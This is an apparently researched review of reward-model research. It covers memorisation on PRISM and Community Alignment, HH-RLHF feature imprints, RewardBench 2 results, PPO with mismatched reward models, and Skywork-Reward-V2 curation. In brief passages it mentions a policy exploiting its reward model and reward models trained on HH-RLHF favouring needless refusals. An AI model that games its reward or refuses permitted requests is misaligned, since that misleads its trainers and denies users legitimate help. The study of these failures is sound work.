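Together, the features explained 56% of the variance in fit on PRISM and 63% on Community Alignment. The figures were 52% and 38% for generalisation, and 39% and 33% for memorisation. Some of the unexplained variance is probably noise, since each estimate of generalisation averages only five models. SHAP describes the small network that makes the predictions, not the reward models, so the associations it finds may not be causal.

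### Pairs with a clear human preference

On PRISM, as the gap between the two human ratings widened, the reward models fit the response pairs they had trained on steadily better and ranked them more confidently. Their performance on pairs they hadn't trained on hardly changed, except when the gap was extreme.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that a good reward model would recognise obvious cases by general rules and memorise the subtle or controversial ones. They attribute this to the models lowering the training loss in the easiest way, by widening the score gap on pairs they already rank correctly.

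The models' poor generalisation to clear cases is a weakness, but it is less obvious that they should have memorised more of the hard pairs. If two people choose different answers to the same prompt, a reward model that receives only the text cannot match both choices. The difference between ratings of 51 and 50 may also be little more than chance, and memorising it would not help with new questions.

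The training method may explain part of the result on PRISM. The loss there included a term based on the rating gap, taken from the recipe for Llama 2. Meta had reported that this term improved performance on clearly different answers and reduced it on similar ones. The Community Alignment models were trained without the term and still showed the pattern. But that dataset has no ratings, so the researchers estimated the gap from prompts that several people had judged. Only about 2% of conversations start with a prompt written in advance for this purpose.

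### Which model wrote the answer

The input does not identify the language model that wrote an answer, but the reward models can learn to recognise that model's style. On PRISM, the reward models' average scores ranked the 21 language models much as people's ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85.

The reward models did worse when a person preferred the answer from the less popular model than when the person preferred the answer from the more popular one. The drop was moderate on pairs the reward models had trained on and large on pairs they had not. The researchers conclude that the reward models learned which models' styles people usually prefer and memorised the exceptions.

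The reward models performed worse on pairs where the same model wrote both answers, especially pairs in the training data. In those pairs, knowing which model wrote an answer does not help identify the better one, so the drop fits the researchers' account. But two answers from the same model are probably also more alike, and so harder to rank by any method.

It makes some sense for a reward model to prefer the style of a better language model, since that model's answers usually are better. But in best-of-N sampling and RLHF, a single policy writes all the competing answers, so recognising which model wrote them doesn't help to rank them. A reward model that relies on this shortcut could therefore have respectable pairwise accuracy on PRISM and still be poor at ranking answers for these uses. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on answers from language models not in the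 training data.

### When the rater joined the project

In Community Alignment, the rater's background mattered more than any other factor except the preference gap. Most of this effect came from raters with no more than a secondary education. The reward models ranked these raters' pairs less well than other raters' pairs, and the difference was larger for pairs the models had not trained on. The models received no information about education, so they could only have picked it up from the prompts and choices.

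The researchers found no difference between this group and other raters in English proficiency or topics. The clearest difference was that nearly all of the group, which made up about 14% of raters, joined in a second recruitment wave intended to include more people with less education. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who created the dataset, report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the two waves ran from April 10 to May 5 and from September 19 to October 7, 2025.

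Verhoeven and colleagues treat the recruitment wave as something the reward models memorised, but the evidence for this is weaker than for model identity. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the analysis cannot separate them. Pay may also have differed, because the company that hired the raters set hourly rates by education and country, from $28 to $90. The group might also have had different tastes or made less consistent choices. Inconsistent choices would produce the same pattern, because a reward model can memorise them but cannot predict new ones. The result does show that what the reward models learned from the other raters transferred poorly to this group.

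### Length and compliance on unseen pairs

On PRISM, length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on generalisation as on fit. The reward models usually ranked a pair correctly without having trained on it when people preferred the longer or more complex answer, but had to memorise the pair when people preferred the shorter one. Controlled tests of finished reward models also show a preference for length, and the PRISM result suggests that this preference is strongest on new material, where users rely on the model most.

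The evidence from Community Alignment is much weaker than that from PRISM. On PRISM, the more distinct words the preferred answer had than the other, the less this feature contributed to memorisation (correlation −0.95). On Community Alignment, the correlation was only 0.07. Its answers all come from one language model, so they may differ too little in length for length to be a useful shortcut.

Pairs were also easiest for the reward models to rank correctly when only the preferred answer complied with the user's request, even in part. The models did worse when people preferred a refusal, and on PRISM they had to memorise several related cases, such as preferred answers with disclaimers. Rewarding compliance is a crude way to reward instruction following, because it favours an attempt over a refusal whether or not the attempt meets the user's detailed requirements.

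Sycophancy had little influence overall. The reward models did worse on unseen pairs when only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question, so they did not simply favour agreement.

In a separate analysis, the team derived features from the reward models' base model instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two answers' internal representations into a few components, and had GPT-5 describe each one. On PRISM, pairs with high fit and high generalisation tended to have long, neutral and compliant preferred answers. The preferred answers in the most memorised pairs tended to be very short, sometimes a single word. Pairs in between often concerned political controversies, on which people plausibly disagree. The components were harder to tell apart on Community Alignment.

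### Would larger reward models do the same?

All these results come from a Llama base model with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than most leading reward models. The team fine-tuned it with LoRA, the method used in the GENIES experiments, and trained only about 2% of the parameters. Earlier research generally finds that such methods cause less memorisation than training the whole network, so full fine-tuning might make the problem worse.

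The researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Their computing budget was smaller this time, so for each pair, eight models were trained on it and two were not. The estimates for individual pairs correlated strongly with those from the smaller model, and the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more and was not much better on unseen pairs. These results make it less likely that the findings are peculiar to one very small model, but provide little evidence about base models with tens of billions of parameters or from other families.

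### Target and spoiler features in HH-RLHF

In *SEAL*, presented at the AAAI conference, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared two public OpenAssistant reward models with 435 million parameters each. Both were trained on the same three datasets, but only one was also trained on HH-RLHF.

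GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in all 160,800 pairs for 19 features. The researchers call helpfulness and harmlessness "target" features, because the dataset is meant to teach them. The other 17 are "spoiler" features, which a reward model might learn by accident. A regression then estimated how many points each feature adds to the score:

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

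Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, $\alpha_i$ absorbs the effect of the prompt, and $\beta_\tau$ is what the researchers call the feature's imprint. The longer preprint, *SEAL* (2024), lists the imprints for each feature, including these:

| Feature | Without HH-RLHF | With HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (target) | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful (target) | 0.79 | 1.08 |
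| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Positive tone | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| May breach someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

Training on HH-RLHF clearly lowered the reward for harmful answers, as intended, and also lowered the reward for eloquence. But an eloquent answer still gained 0.81 points, not much less than a helpful one.

Honesty has a slightly negative imprint in both reward models. The imprint is estimated with all the other features held constant, so a negative value doesn't mean that the models prefer lies. GPT-4 Turbo also labelled about 95% of the answers honest, which leaves few dishonest ones to compare. Still, there is no sign in the results that HH-RLHF taught the model to reward honesty in its own right.

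The model trained on HH-RLHF agreed with the recorded choice on 74% of the dataset's pairs, compared with 57% for the other model. The 26% of pairs it got wrong, despite having trained on them, included 8% that the other model got right. Unlike Verhoeven and colleagues, Revel and colleagues did not hold out any pairs, so their comparison cannot distinguish memorisation from learning general lessons.

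Many of these disagreements may not be the reward model's mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither answer in 73% of the pairs. In the rest, they matched the human choice 86% of the time when both reward models had ranked the pair correctly, but only 34% when both had ranked it wrongly. The human labels on the misranked pairs may be noisy, or the reward models and GPT-4 Turbo may share a bias. Either way, this is another reason to doubt that a reward model should memorise every hard pair.

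To test the effect of wording, the team had a small Mistral model rewrite 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by roughly a tenth when the chosen answer became less positive in tone, or the rejected one more positive. This suggests that the reward model uses tone as a shortcut, much as the PRISM models use length. But tone is one of the study's least reliable labels. Two other language models labelled a sample of the data, and their judgements of tone and eloquence agreed poorly with GPT-4 Turbo's.

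The two studies differ most on refusals. The reward model trained on HH-RLHF learned to score refusals higher, while models trained on PRISM did poorly whenever people preferred a refusal. Many HH-RLHF prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so refusing is often the better reply, whereas PRISM's users mostly wanted an answer. Each tendency suits the prompts it was learned from, but if it carries over to other prompts, the HH-RLHF model will favour needless refusals and the PRISM models will favour answering requests that should be refused.

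## RewardBench 2: accuracy on factuality, precise instructions and four other domains

A habit such as favouring refusals can help a reward model on some test prompts and hurt it on others, so developers compare reward models on benchmarks that cover several kinds of task. The most widely used is RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. In 2025 the institute released RewardBench 2, which is harder and has separate tests of factual accuracy and of following precise instructions.

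### Why scores on the first RewardBench stopped being informative

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version of RewardBench, which consists of pairs of a better and a worse answer. Most of the Chat section pairs a strong chatbot's answer with a weak one's. In some Chat Hard pairs, the worse answer is well written but answers the wrong question. The Safety section tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and a real answer when it only sounds dangerous. The Reasoning section pairs correct mathematics or code with faulty versions.

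Good reward models soon had similar scores near the maximum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists seven models with average scores between 89.4% and 93.6%, all scoring above 94% on the Chat section. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports 95.0% for INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model.

There are also reasons to doubt that the remaining differences reflect quality. The maintainers of the Hugging Face leaderboard have frozen it and warn that many of the top models were trained on unintentionally contaminated data, which usually means data that overlapped with the test. A preference for length is also enough to get most of the easiest set of chat pairs right. According to the maintainers' statistics, the better answer and its prompt together average 2,283 characters in that set, compared with 646 for the worse answer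 and its prompt. In several other sets, the better answer is the shorter one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies after RLHF.

### One right answer against three wrong ones

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that real users typed to chatbots. The researchers also compared the prompts with twenty common benchmarks and found no overlap.

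In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model is correct only if it scores the right answer highest, so random guessing would get 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, partly because they must now rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranked 93% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would do this only about 80% of the time ($0.93^3 \approx 0.80$).

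| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | How the team made the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the constraint, and people checked the quality |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | Majority vote among many generated answers, then a check by people |
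| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as appropriate | GPT-4o applied a rubric, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | Wrong answers respond to an altered question; people checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | The team wrote the items with help from AI and checked them |

For factuality, the team collected ordinary answers and others from models told to make subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group of four, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. In one remaining item, about the differences between Test and one-day cricket, a wrong answer mentions an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

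The factuality labels rest on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, which is weaker evidence of truth than a check against a reliable source. Both models may make the same mistake, and dropping the items on which they disagree removes many of the harder cases. The researchers themselves read only a sample of the items. A high factuality score therefore shows that a reward model's scores match the judgements of GPT-4o and Claude on relatively clear errors.

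The labels for precise instructions are more dependable. The team added a constraint to each prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and a program checked whether each answer met it. The same language model wrote all four answers to a prompt, which keeps their quality similar in other respects. A reward model therefore can't succeed by recognising a better model's style, as the reward models trained on PRISM often seemed to do. The domain's main weakness is that it has only 160 prompts, so a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

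Ties has a different scoring rule because its questions have several correct answers. It tests whether a reward model scores the correct answers above the wrong ones, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between correct answers. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" a score of 5.0, "green" 4.5 and "brown" 2.0. This model would do well on both parts. If it gave "red" 9.0 instead, it would fail the second part. RLHF with that model would then push a policy harder towards always answering "red" than towards answering correctly.

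### Scores by domain in 2025 and 2026

In the top list that the team published in 2025, no trained reward model exceeded 45% on precise instructions, while factuality scores ranged from about 63% to 81%. The version of *RewardBench 2* presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, which the conference website lists as *RewardEval*, adds newer models. These are some of its results, in per cent:

| Model | Precise instructions | Factuality | Safety | Mathematics | Ties | Focus | Average |
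|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 66.3 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 72B (LLM judge) | 54.4 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 61.9 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 41.9 | 74.1 | 96.4 | 69.9 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 41.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
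| Allen Institute, Llama 70B | 41.9 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 42.5 | 69.9 | 93.3 | 62.8 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 73.1 |

Precise instructions are the hardest domain for all 21 models in the full list. On about a third of the prompts, even Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on far more public preference pairs than its predecessor, gives the highest score to an answer that breaks the prompt's constraint. A short program can check whether an answer meets the constraint, so disagreements about taste can't explain the low scores.

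In June 2026 Skywork-Reward-V2 still had the highest score of the trained reward models compared in *Skill-RM* (2026), but LLM judges with written guidance had overtaken it on precise instructions. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the chosen and rejected answers in HelpSteer3-Preference and write criteria that separate them. For each new prompt, the system gives a judge the most relevant criteria. With these criteria, the open model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 67.5% to 81.9% on precise instructions and from 76.6% to 80.6% on factuality, but fell from 83.3% to 72.4% on safety. An open preference dataset can evidently help a judge recognise when an answer follows instructions without any change to the judge's weights.

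Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, wrote one guide for each domain and gave it to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model's average accuracy over the five domains other than Ties rose from 68.3% to 86.8%, with 84.4% on factuality and 76.1% on precise instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 84.7% on the same five domains.

The improvement is weaker evidence about new tasks than its size suggests, because the team based each guide on 100 items from the benchmark itself, and the judge could learn the benchmark's labelling conventions from them. This may explain most of the rise on safety, from 68.0% to 96.4%, since what counts as a proper refusal is partly a matter of convention. For precise instructions, using 100 items for the guide also left only 60 for the test.

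### Skywork data, Tulu data and the base model

Public reward models differ in so many ways that a leaderboard can't show which choices matter. For a controlled comparison, the *RewardBench 2* team trained about 120 reward models of its own with the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers used the Skywork collection, the Tulu 3 mixture of about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, or both. The table shows the best result for each combination of data and base model:

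| Base model | Training data | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT) | Tulu | 74.3 | 35.6 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 63.5 |
| | Skywork | 62.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 66.7 |
| | Both | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| | Skywork | 62.5 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 70.5 |
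| | Both | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 31.9 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
| | Skywork | 60.6 | 31.9 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 64.5 |
| | Both | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 73.3 |

*SFT (supervised fine-tuning) means that the model has learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. The average includes Ties.*

Across the five base models that were trained on each dataset separately, reward models trained on Tulu data scored 8 to 13 points higher on factuality than those trained on Skywork data. Skywork data gave higher scores on focus, by 7 to 22 points, and on safety, by 5 to 9 points. Training on both datasets together gave the highest average score for every base model.

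The content of the datasets explains some of this. The Skywork collection's pairs on when to refuse suit the Safety domain, and its polished answers with deliberate flaws resemble the wrong answers in the Focus domain. The advantage of Tulu data on factuality is harder to interpret because GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs and also helped to label the factuality test. These reward models may partly have learned GPT-4o's judgement of what is accurate. The Tulu mixture is also more than three times as large as the Skywork collection, and the team found that using only part of either dataset reduced performance.

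Reward models did not learn to check precise instructions from either dataset. Scores in that domain stayed between 31.9% and 45.0% for every combination, and larger base models did not help. With both datasets, moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised factuality from 74.3% to 81.3% but lowered precise instructions from 44.4% to 41.9%. With the Tulu base models, factuality rose from 73.3% to 80.8% and precise instructions fell from 38.8% to 36.9%. A larger model probably holds more factual knowledge, whereas checking a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter, depends on a detail that seldom decides which answer people or GPT-4o prefer.

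In mathematics, the base model mattered most. Qwen's chat models are strong at mathematics, and the small Qwen reward model scored 71.6% when trained on Skywork data or on both datasets, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama's 69.9%. With Tulu data alone, however, it scored 64.5%, about the same as the others.

Reward models also scored higher when they started from a chat model instead of a raw pretrained one. With the same preference data, the average score rose from 64.9% to 72.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.2% to 73.3% for Qwen. Factuality rose by only 2 to 5 points, and most of the gain came from the other domains.

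Reward models also slightly favour text from their own base model. The researchers had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built on Qwen or Tulu did the same for Qwen or Tulu. The pattern held among reward models trained on the same data.

In a smaller result relevant to memorisation, a second pass through the data sometimes helped, which it did not in the experiments on PRISM and Community Alignment. For one setup with Tulu data, average accuracy rose from 60.0% after one pass to 63.5% after two, then fell to 61.9% after three. The best number of passes seems to depend on the data and the learning rate.

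### Predicting best-of-N results

RewardBench 2 also tests whether its scores predict practical usefulness. The SFT version of Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, which cover mathematics, code, reasoning, chat, factual questions (PopQA) and checkable instructions (IFEval). Each of 113 reward models then chose the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its choices was 0.87. Of RewardBench 2's six domains, factuality was the best predictor.

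The link was weaker for PopQA and IFEval, even though they are the benchmarks closest to truthfulness and instruction following. RewardBench 2 reports that results on these two also correlate less with results on the other benchmarks.

The 113 reward models differ widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain but less useful for choosing between two good models. For example, one reward model scored 60.0% on RewardBench 2 and averaged 53.6 in the best-of-16 test, while another scored 68.7% and averaged 52.4. The team also chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many right that choosing between their answers mattered less. The correlation may therefore not hold for today's language models.

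All these outcomes are benchmark scores, which measure whether the chosen answers were correct or rated highly by an automatic grader, not whether people would vote for them.

### Reinforcement learning with matched and mismatched reward models

The team also trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B with 17 different reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. The prompts came from the Tulu preference data. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. The table shows seven of the runs:

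| Reward model's base | Reward model's training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT) | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT) | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT) | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT) | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT) | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
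| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Low scores on RewardBench 2 identified reward models that held the policy back or damaged it, but among better reward models, the scores barely predicted how well the policy would perform. Nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and had trained on Tulu prompts scored between 49.8% and 68.7% on the benchmark, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show the damage if a policy learned to exploit its reward model later in training.

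The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and in the best-of-16 test, yet they raised the policy to only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. The gap remained with a second setting of the KL penalty. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same pretrained Llama model, so the mismatch comes from their later training as assistants. The team tested only reward models that used the policy's tokenizer, which excluded Qwen.

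The experiments don't show why the mismatch does so much harm. The Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the starting policy's answers, so the problem probably begins when training moves the policy towards other kinds of answer. Reward models also score text from their own base model slightly higher, which may contribute by rewarding a Tulu policy for imitating Llama's style.

A mismatch in prompts lowered scores less. Two reward models built on Tulu but trained only on Skywork data produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5, and adding the Tulu pairs raised the score to 60.4. With so few runs and a single policy, the exact sizes of both effects are uncertain.

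RM-Bench and the first RewardBench also gave the Llama-based reward models high scores, so they would not have revealed the problem either. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench had a correlation of 0.97 across the 17 reward models, although the few very bad models account for some of that. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a base model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the finished reward model.

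## Skywork-Reward-V2: what curating 26 million public pairs changes

In the Allen Institute's comparison of training data, no reward model scored above 45% on precise instructions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 66% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, using the same loss and one of the same base models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They mainly changed the data, gathering 40 million public preference pairs (SynPref-40M) and keeping 26 million of them to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

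### Why existing datasets had stopped helping

The team first compared 31 leading open reward models on the original RewardBench and on newer tests. Among models scoring above about 80% on RewardBench, higher scores there did not reliably come with higher scores on the other tests. For example, Skywork's earlier reward model based on Gemma 2 27B scored 94.3% on RewardBench and averaged 71.2% over seven benchmarks, while a variant with a modified training method scored 94.4% on RewardBench but averaged only 65.0%. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so most of the leading models were variations on one approach.

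The researchers then trained a reward model in the same way on each of about 40 popular public datasets. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Training data | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot Arena votes | RM-Bench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 | 64.4 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Tulu 3 mixture (8B version) | 64.8 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
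| HelpSteer2 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 52.2 | 69.4 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 31.3 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 44.8 |
| All datasets combined | 65.8 | 65.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 |

The best single dataset, a mixture that the Allen Institute made for its OLMo 2 models, gave an average score of 69.4%, slightly better than all the datasets combined. Training on Arena votes gave the best predictions of other Arena votes but poor results on most other tests. Training on the harmlessness data gave worse-than-chance predictions of Arena votes, probably because it teaches reward models to prefer refusals.

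### Sorting 40 million pairs

The pairs come from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% contain text written by language models. About 40% involve requests for information and 33% involve code. The team started from its earlier 80,000-pair collection and built up about a million pairs over eight rounds of checking.

Before anyone judges a pair, a language model describes the task, how objective and controversial the choice is, and what the user would want. It also writes a guideline for judging that pair. For the question about boiling water on Everest, the guideline might be to check the temperature first and then the one-sentence limit. A human annotator then decides which answer is better. Annotators must check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They may consult chatbots but must make the decision themselves.

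Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. That comes to roughly 100,000 pairs, well under 1% of the final dataset.

In each round, the team trains a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tests it on pairs labelled by people. It then searches the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. If the reward model gives the human choice a probability of $p$, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

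$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A wrongly ranked pair therefore adds eight new pairs, a pair with $p = 0.6$ adds four, and a pair with $p = 0.95$ adds one. Several language models label the new pairs, using a prompt that includes up to eight similar pairs with human labels. The team combines the votes from repeated runs of each model, then combines the results across models.

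The team filters the remaining tens of millions of pairs without having people label them, using the best reward model from the eight rounds and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. A pair passes if its original label agrees with the gold model and with either the best model or the panel of language models. The final set excludes about 14 million pairs. To train an experimental "40M" version of the largest Llama reward model, the team adds back discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

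To test the filter, people judged random samples of its decisions. They agreed with the original label on 86% of the pairs it kept, and with the swapped label on 92% of the pairs it reversed. When the two older Skywork reward models were used as the filter, agreement was 71% and 60%. Many labels in public datasets are evidently wrong by the standards of careful annotators, though some of the discarded pairs may have had responses too similar in quality to rank.

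### How much the human checking contributed

The researchers tracked the average benchmark score over the eight rounds with different kinds of filtering, using an early version of the data:

| Round | No filtering | Filtered by models alone | Filtered with human guidance | Human guidance, with wrong pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
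| 5 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs after the eighth round produced a reward model no better than the one the team had started with. After training on just the first 290,000 curated pairs in the final run, the model outperformed the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

A more detailed experiment covered only the first round. Having language models filter the new pairs without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9 points. Having people filter the pairs directly raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model.

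Most of the benefit of human annotation came from people who had the means to check what they were reading, so the gains do not show that people are simply better judges than language models. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had descriptions and guidelines written by language models, and to 3.2 under the full protocol, which added search engines and chatbots. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for reasons unrelated to the annotation, so unaided human judgement may have added nothing.

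### Random errors and consistent errors

The failure of unfiltered data is surprising, because Shen and colleagues had concluded that reward models maintain their performance until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. They tested this by randomly swapping chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. With 30% of labels swapped, however, 14 of 16 reward models kept 89% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 79%. If that model's peak was 70%, its accuracy would have fallen to 55%, barely better than guessing.

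The Bradley-Terry model explains why random errors do limited damage. Suppose people prefer an answer with probability $q$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is swapped. The reward model then learns the probability

$$q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this gives 0.66. The better answer still scores higher, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 0.7. Shen and colleagues also saw predictions move towards 50% instead of reversing. This damage may not show up in pairwise accuracy, but it matters for RLHF, which depends on the size of the gap.

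The argument fails if the errors are consistent. If labellers often wrongly prefer the longer answer, the reward model learns to favour length, and more data of the same kind strengthens that bias. This probably explains why filtering helped the Skywork team so much even though random noise does little harm.

Shen and colleagues also found that a dataset's relevance to the task mattered more than its size. On RewardBench, UltraFeedback gave the best results for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, at every size they tried. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Choosing pairs whose two answers were less alike mainly helped the smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters.

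### Which judgements improve with more data

Unfiltered data can still be useful if it comes from a good source. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of replies from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with users' votes as labels. The effect of more data depended on what the test measured:

- **Flawed answers.** All sizes became steadily better at rejecting answers with inserted factual errors and polished answers that miss the question.
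- **Correctness.** On mathematics, code, exam questions and checkable instructions, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on instructions and one coding test but got worse on some harder tests, and the smallest model did not improve on any.
- **General preference.** Predictions of Arena votes, HelpSteer2 ratings and GPT-4's judgements did not improve with more data at any size.

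The researchers suspect that the last result partly reflects style. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second kept rising, so more data reduced the bias towards length. On a test whose labels favour long answers, some of that improvement will be scored as error.

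The source of the votes made a large difference. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange scored 72.5% on RM-Bench, compared with about 61% when trained on the same number from Reddit or Quora. Removing pairs that an existing reward model ranked the other way improved results for Quora on every benchmark but helped much less for StackExchange, which moderates its content more strictly.

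A reward model trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics forum did almost as well on RewardBench as one trained on pairs from the whole site (83.3% compared with 84.4%). The models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics, however, did no better than chance on chat. Forum voters reward clear explanations as well as correct results, which may be why models trained on their votes generalise to other subjects.

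WorldPM training also helped models that were later trained on other datasets, but it improved instruction following only in the largest model. For models later trained on HelpSteer2, it raised accuracy on checkable instructions from 59.2% to 63.6% at 72 billion parameters but lowered it from 58.8% to 57.3% at 7 billion.

### RM-Bench and JudgeBench

The Skywork models made some of their largest gains on two benchmarks that directly test whether a reward model judges substance rather than style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs right and wrong answers that differ as little as possible. In one example, the right answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

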